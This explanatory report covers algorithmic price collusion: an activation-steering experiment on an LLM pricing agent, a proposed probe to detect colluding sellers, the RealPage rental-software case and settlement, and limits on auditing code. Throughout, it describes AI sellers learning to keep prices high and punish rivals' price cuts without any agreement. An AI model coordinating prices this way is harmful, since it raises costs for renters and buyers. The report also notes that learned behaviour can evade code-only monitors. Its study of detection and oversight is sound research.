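No published study appears to have measured how accurately a probe distinguishes colluding sellers from competing ones that received the same prompt. The closest study is *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the standard test market and gave every seller the same instruction to maximise long-run profit.

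Starting from each period in ten completed runs, the researchers simulated the next ten periods several times. They used the results to pick the 50 periods that most favoured high profits (the collusive set) and the 50 that most favoured competition. They averaged the model's activations during its reasoning in each set, then subtracted the competitive average from the collusive one. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model was setting prices.

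| Change to the activations | Average price | Collusion index by profit |
|---|---|---|
| Direction subtracted | 1.494 | 0.01 |
| None | 1.669 | 0.44 |
| Direction added | 1.766 | 0.78 |

The sellers' prompts were identical, so this is better evidence about pricing than the committee results. It shows that changing the activations can move prices almost to the competitive level or well above it, but not that an auditor could detect collusion by measuring the same direction. The direction might only represent a preference for higher numbers, which would raise a monopolist's price too.

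### Testing a probe on pricing agents

A proper test would give competing and colluding sellers identical prompts, because even small differences in wording can change prices substantially, as Garra found and Fish and colleagues also found. Sellers given the same prompt should still vary enough in their prices to provide both groups. The margin of error reported in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* implies that average prices across 20 runs had a standard deviation of about 0.15, a third of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

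The experiment could work like this:

1. Run many pairs of sellers in the standard test market, using one open-weight model and one prompt that asks only for profit.
2. Return to a saved point in each run and force one seller to cut its price.
3. Label a pair as colluding if its prices are high and the rival's response makes the cut unprofitable. Label it as competing if its prices stay close to the competitive level. Keep pairs with high prices but no effective punishment as a third group.
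4. Train the probe on some of the colluding and competing pairs, and test it on the rest and on the third group.
5. Compare it with a classifier that sees only prices and sales, and with a monitor that reads the sellers' reasoning.

The probe could detect the price level instead of collusion, since each seller's prompt includes its recent prices. Colluding sellers' prompts would contain many prices near 1.80, and competing sellers' prompts many near 1.50. The third group provides one check on this. Another is to add sellers that compete in a market where 1.80 is the competitive price, which requires setting μ to 0.50 instead of 0.25. The instructions can stay the same because they don't describe demand. If the probe flagged these competing sellers as often as the colluding ones, it would be detecting high prices.

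A stricter version would also give both groups the same price history. Mohsin and Rahman point out that activations depend only on the model's weights and the text it has processed. Two copies of one model that have processed the same text therefore have the same activations, whatever they do next. The researchers would therefore have to train some copies until they punished price cuts and others until they competed, then show both kinds the same history. They would need several copies of each kind, and would have to test the probe on copies that weren't used to train it, so that it couldn't succeed by detecting quirks of individual copies.

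Either version needs many more examples of competing sellers than the number of honest runs in NARCBench. With 2,000 independent examples, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms, enough for a reasonable estimate of how often the probe would flag an honest seller.

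## Inspecting RealPage's rental pricing software

In the best-known American court case over pricing software, the Justice Department accused competing landlords of giving private data to a shared supplier, RealPage, and of agreeing to use its software in ways that aligned their rents. Activation probes and forced price cuts are ways to uncover something different from this alleged conduct, a strategy that software has learned by itself.

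RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents for apartments. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studied 50 American metropolitan areas. It found that about a quarter of the apartment buildings in its data used pricing software by the end of 2019, and that more than 95% of those users were RealPage customers.

### How the software produced a rent

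RealPage licenses three pricing products. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the proposed settlement with RealPage, describes the newest, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), in some detail. In outline, it works like this:

1. AIRM collects records from the programs that landlords use to manage leases and collect rent. These records include applications, new leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts.
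2. RealPage trains three models on records from many landlords. One predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for an apartment. The other two predict whether a current tenant will renew, one before the landlord has approved a renewal rent and one after.
3. For a particular building, the software combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand.
4. It recommends a rent for each floor plan, or group of similar apartments. The recommendation depends partly on how many apartments the landlord aims to lease.
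5. Fixed rules called guardrails can override the recommendation.
6. The landlord accepts or rejects the rent, or lets the software accept it automatically.

Advertised rents are public, but negotiated discounts and the number of leases about to expire in a building are not. AIRM and an older product, YieldStar, used such private data from competing landlords both to train models and to recommend rents. The third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied on data that each landlord entered, which sometimes included private information about competitors.

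Some of the alleged harm came from the software's guardrails. According to the complaint, competitors' data determined a price floor and a price ceiling for each floor plan. The software would not recommend a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling.

Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling is $2,200. Based only on demand for a landlord's own units, the rent would be $1,700 in half the months and $2,300 in the other half, averaging $2,000. If the software enforces the floor but lets rents exceed the ceiling, it recommends $1,800 and $2,300, and the average rises to $2,050. This rule raises rents without any learning, and an inspector could find it by reading the code.

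### What the Justice Department alleged

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. They made two claims under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which generally requires an agreement: that the landlords and RealPage agreed to share sensitive data, and that they agreed to align prices by using AIRM and YieldStar as RealPage had designed them. They separately accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rental pricing software.

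RealPage's customers signed licences and supplied data, and the dispute is over whether these arrangements were unlawful. The case therefore doesn't depend on what the models learned. Two Q-learning sellers, by contrast, can learn to punish each other's price cuts without making any agreement.

When the Justice Department sued RealPage, it quoted the company as describing its products as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and avoiding "the race to the bottom in down markets", and as saying that "a rising tide raises all ships". The complaint also alleges that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. Such evidence can show what the company and its clients intended, but not how much rents rose.

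In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a similar lawsuit over pricing software used by Atlantic City hotels, without examining the model. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) explains that the court found three allegations sufficient for the case to proceed: that the hotels gave current private data to a common platform, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed the platform's recommendations at a very high rate. An auditor could check the first allegation against data transfers and the third against acceptance logs.

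### RealPage's defence

RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing. Its chief executive said the software helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions", and the company insists its data historically pushed rents lower, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025). In National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman defends the company's past use of private data by saying the data was "aggregated and anonymized".

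Anonymity is a weak answer to the allegation that the software aligned competitors' rents, because it can recommend higher rents to two competitors without revealing whose data it used. The argument that landlords decide independently is stronger if they often rejected the recommendations, and RealPage's records could show how often they did. The economic evidence gives some support to the claim about lower rents, at least for recessions.

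### Settlements and continuing lawsuits

RealPage and the Justice Department filed their proposed settlement in November 2025. In May 2026, Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge had approved it.

The department has also continued to settle with landlords. In July it filed a *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on a proposed decree against Willow Bridge. On 4 September it filed another *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle, one of the largest apartment managers in the country.

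Nine states are still suing RealPage and three landlords. RealPage argued that its federal settlement made the states' claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The court refused to dismiss the case around the end of September 2026, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports. States had already settled with two other landlords, Greystar and LivCor, and LivCor agreed to pay $7 million.

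Renters brought their own class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court has approved settlements totaling nearly $360 million. The District of Columbia is also suing, but a judge cancelled the jury trial planned for 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Because of the settlements and delays, the main allegations have yet to be tested at trial.

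### Whether the software raised rents

Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings that used pricing software with buildings that didn't, from 2005 to 2019. They had no access to the algorithms and worked out who had adopted the software from sources such as industry surveys and press releases.

They considered two ways software could affect rents, each of which leads to different predictions. The software could help landlords respond faster to market conditions, or it could recommend rents that maximised its users' joint profit.

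| Comparison | If the software responds faster | If the software coordinates rents | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users against non-users in a recession | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Rents at least as high, emptier buildings | Lower rents, fuller buildings |
| Users against non-users in a recovery | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
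| Users with more neighbours on the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |

The recession result is good evidence that the software responded faster, and it supports part of RealPage's defence. The last row suggests coordination. Having more neighbours who used a different company's software had no significant effect, which is also consistent with coordination. But the same pattern could appear without coordination if costs happened to rise in neighbourhoods where many landlords used the software.

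Harrington has proposed a related test for whether competitors unlawfully agreed to adopt a third party's pricing algorithm. The test is whether prices rise as more competitors adopt it and whether adopters charge more than non-adopters. Software that maximised its users' joint profit should produce both effects. Prices should rise with adoption because fewer of the customers a user loses by raising its price would go to non-adopters. Adopters should charge more because non-adopters still set prices in their own interest.

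The rental data meet the first condition but meet the second only during the recovery, so the result of Harrington's test could depend on which years an auditor examined. Users can also charge more than non-users because they respond faster to rising demand, so the second condition is weak evidence by itself.

### Testing independent against joint profit maximisation

To deal with costs more directly, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities chose among apartments. They then compared two models of pricing, one in which users of the software maximised their own profits and one in which they maximised their joint profit. The test has three steps:

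1. Calculate the profit margin that each model implies, given the estimated demand.
2. Subtract that margin from the rent to find the implied cost.
3. Check whether the implied costs vary with factors that should affect margins but not costs. The better model is the one whose costs vary less with these factors.

For example, suppose two sellers in the standard test market each charge 1.925 and serve 36.5% of buyers, but the auditor doesn't know their costs. If each seller maximises its own profit, the margin is 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.365) ≈ 0.394, so the unit cost is 1.531. If they maximise joint profit, the margin is 0.925, so the unit cost is 1. The auditor can't tell from the price and market shares alone which model is right.

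Suppose buyers in a second town have a better alternative to both products, which raises the value of buying nothing from 0 to 0.25. The sellers there charge 1.75, and each serves a third of buyers. The own-profit model now implies a cost of 1.375, while the joint-profit model still implies 1. Joint profit maximisation is the better explanation unless costs really are lower in towns where buyers have better alternatives.

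In the rental data, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among YieldStar users, and also among LRO users before RealPage bought LRO from a competitor in December 2017. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. After the purchase, the test of full coordination across the merged company was not statistically significant, which Calder-Wang and Kim consider consistent with the two products not yet being fully integrated.

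They estimate that in 2019 the average margin per apartment was $25 a month higher under joint profit maximisation than under independent pricing. They put the total for 4.2 million apartments at about $1.5 billion a year, but $25 × 12 × 4.2 million is only $1.26 billion. The $25 also measures harm only if users of the same software were still coordinating in 2019, and the clearest test results come from before the merger.

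A PYMNTS article suggests that coordination might add so little because landlords don't compete very hard for tenants when most buildings are nearly full. A landlord can then raise its rent without coordinating and lose few tenants, because its competitors have little room for them.

The test compares only two models, so the better one could still be wrong. Sharing information can change rents even when every landlord competes. To account for this, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes working out which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords competed, whatever information they had. Rents that no plausible cost could explain would point to strategies that punish competitors over time.

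Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a positive result could justify further investigation or count as a "plus factor", circumstantial evidence that helps a court infer an agreement from similar prices. They don't claim to show how coordination arose or whether it was illegal. After a positive result, access to the algorithms could help explain how the coordination happened.

### What the settlement restricts

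The settlement doesn't limit rents directly. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) restricts the data and features of RealPage's software instead. Its main terms are:

- When it recommends a rent, the software generally can't use private data that RealPage holds on other owners' buildings.
- RealPage can train models on other owners' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It can use their rents only to train the model that predicts renewals after the landlord has approved an offer.
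- The three existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new models trained on such data can't distinguish areas within the country at all.
- If the software limits how much a recommendation can change from one day to the next, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases, and the landlord must choose it.
- The software can accept rents automatically only within limits that the landlord has set.
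- RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make it harder to reject them.

The software must also let landlords go as far below the price floor as above the ceiling. In the earlier example, a landlord that allowed rents up to 5% above the $2,200 ceiling would also have to allow rents up to 5% below the $1,800 floor. The recommendations would then be $1,710 and $2,300, and the average rent would fall from $2,050 to $2,005.

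The geographical limit is meant to stop models from learning about local competition. The Justice Department reasons that states tend to be larger than the largest local markets. This reasoning fits Texas better than Rhode Island, which lies entirely within the Providence metropolitan area.

The ban on using private data to recommend rents has exceptions. The software can use another owner's data for a building with less than two years of its own records, but only if the data comes from a different metropolitan area and the building's owner has no comparable building. The software can also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024.

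The ban on using "Unaffiliated Property Data" has a less obvious gap, because the term excludes anything a landlord itself enters about a competitor's building. RealPage can't train models on these entries or show them to other owners, but the wording doesn't clearly stop the software from using them to recommend a rent to the landlord that entered them. That gap is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's assurance that recommendations will rely only on public data and the owner's own private data.

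The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked about this in its comments on the settlement (AAI, 2026). It also asked how the terms would prevent RealPage from setting common pricing rules, which can raise prices without any shared data. For example, if both sellers in the standard test market used software that set prices as if the other seller would always match them, each would charge the monopoly price of 1.925.

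The settlement partly addresses this problem. When a building has too few records of its own, RealPage sometimes uses a synthetic curve, which is a demand or supply curve made without private data. It can no longer use the same synthetic curve for different owners in one metropolitan area, but competing landlords can still use the same software.

Pinnacle's proposed decree is stricter about training. It would bar Pinnacle from using third-party pricing software that contains an algorithm trained on data from outside Pinnacle, however old the data is. It would also bar Pinnacle from agreeing with competitors to use a particular product.

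### What a monitor can check

The settlement provides for a monitor, whom the Justice Department selects and RealPage pays. The monitor serves for three years, and the department can extend this by up to 18 months. The monitor can interview staff and obtain the following:

- the software's code and pseudocode, which is a plain-language description of the program's steps
- documents showing how RealPage trains the models
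- documents showing how the software determines rents
- documents showing whether RealPage uses or shares private data

Different terms call for different evidence.

| Restriction | How a monitor could check it |
|---|---|
| No private data from competitors when recommending a rent | Trace the inputs through the code, then change a competitor's private data and see whether the rent changes |
| Training data at least 12 months old | Compare the dates in the training files with the date of training |
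| Equal room below the floor and above the ceiling | Read the rule, then test it with very weak and very strong demand |
| Freedom to reject recommendations | Examine contracts and staff incentives, and compare acceptance rates before and after the settlement |

Some of these checks require running the software. The monitor's listed powers don't expressly include test runs or getting copies of the trained models, but the monitor can take other steps that it and the department consider necessary. A monitor that relied only on code and documents could miss a difference between the version RealPage described and the version landlords use.

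The monitor's annual reports to the Justice Department generally stay confidential, so renters and outside researchers may never learn how thoroughly the monitor tested the software.

### What the code leaves out

Reading the code would show the software's objective, inputs and fixed rules, but not what its models learned from data. For example, the judgment mentions random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The same code can build different trees from different data, because training determines the questions in each tree and the predictions at the ends of its branches.

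This matters for the model that predicts whether tenants will accept a renewal offer. If most landlords in a city raised rents at the same time, most tenants would have renewed because they had no cheaper options. A model trained on these records could underestimate how many tenants would leave if only one landlord raised its rent, the same error that sellers make when they ignore their rivals in estimating demand. Software that used this prediction might recommend high rents to every client, even if its code contained no instruction to collude.

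Using data that is a year older wouldn't remove this error, because the older records would show the same pattern. An inspector could check for it by using the trained model to predict how many tenants would leave after rent increases of different sizes, then comparing those predictions with what happened when a single landlord varied its renewal offers at random. A large gap would mean that the model was underestimating competition, whether or not RealPage had intended it to.

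### Harrington's proposal to prohibit certain algorithms

In 2018, Harrington proposed that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties. An authority would look for these properties by examining the code, or by feeding the algorithm data and recording the prices it sets. Using a prohibited algorithm would be unlawful even if competitors had never made an agreement.

The authority would first need to know which properties to prohibit. Harrington suggested letting learning algorithms set prices in simulated markets and identifying properties that appear when the algorithms collude but not when they compete. Researchers could then test how banning those properties affected prices. This test matters because a ban might not lower prices. For example, Harrington's idea of prohibiting algorithms that respond to a rival's past prices would not have covered Courthoud's sellers, which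 reached high prices without seeing their rivals' prices.

The RealPage settlement resembles Harrington's approach because it bans certain inputs and rules, though only for one company. A New York law goes further and bans building owners from using software like RealPage's to set rents. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge has temporarily blocked the law. The judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law regulates speech protected by the First Amendment. New York has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*.

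### Why no checker works for every program

An authority cannot fully automate such a ban, because no checker can correctly determine from the code of every pricing program whether it will ever behave in a prohibited way. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953.

To see why, suppose a pricing program works through one step of an unrelated calculation each period. It charges the competitive price, 1.473, until the calculation finishes, and then charges 1.925 forever. A checker that could always determine whether such a program would ever raise its price could also determine whether any calculation would ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation.

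An auditor can still test a particular frozen policy. Mapping two Q-learning policies or calculating a best response always finishes, because there are only finitely many situations to check.

Larger software can have too many situations to check in practice, but an auditor can ask a narrower question. Running the program in the example for a million periods would show whether it raises its price in that time, but not whether it would do so later.

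### Regulators' powers and audit duties

Outside a settlement, an authority needs legal power to obtain the software. According to a 2021 paper on algorithms by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigators without such access can collect prices from websites and pose as shoppers, while those with access can also read code and run the system on chosen inputs. The OECD's 2023 note cites the Trivago case as an example of an authority obtaining code and data.

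Regulators could learn more about a pricing algorithm by ordering experiments than by demanding documents. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA require large technology firms it has designated to carry out a specified test. That regime doesn't cover ordinary hotel companies, so the CMA can't use this power in its 2026 hotel inquiry.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act similarly lets the European Commission demand access to the algorithms of the largest platforms. These platforms must also submit an independently audited description of how they profile consumers. The description could help uncover personalised pricing, but the Act doesn't require ordinary sellers to have their pricing algorithms audited.

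In the United States, the FTC ordered nine companies in 2026 to provide information but did not require an audit. A Senate bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, would let antitrust authorities audit pricing algorithms that they suspect of harming consumers. It would also require companies to disclose that they use algorithms to set prices. Hartline and colleagues' regret audit would instead make sellers responsible for keeping records that show competitive pricing.

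In the United States, the most specific duties currently come from settlements. Twice a year, a compliance officer at RealPage must audit several software features, including the price floor and the limits on automatic acceptance. Pinnacle must audit its staff every year and let the Justice Department inspect the code of any pricing software it develops.

If Pinnacle uses outside software, it must accept a monitor unless the vendor is a company other than RealPage and certifies that the software meets the decree's requirements. Certification is cheaper than an independent inspection, but it relies on the vendor to vouch for its own product. The certificate mainly covers data and fixed rules, so software that learned from permitted data to keep rents high could still qualify.
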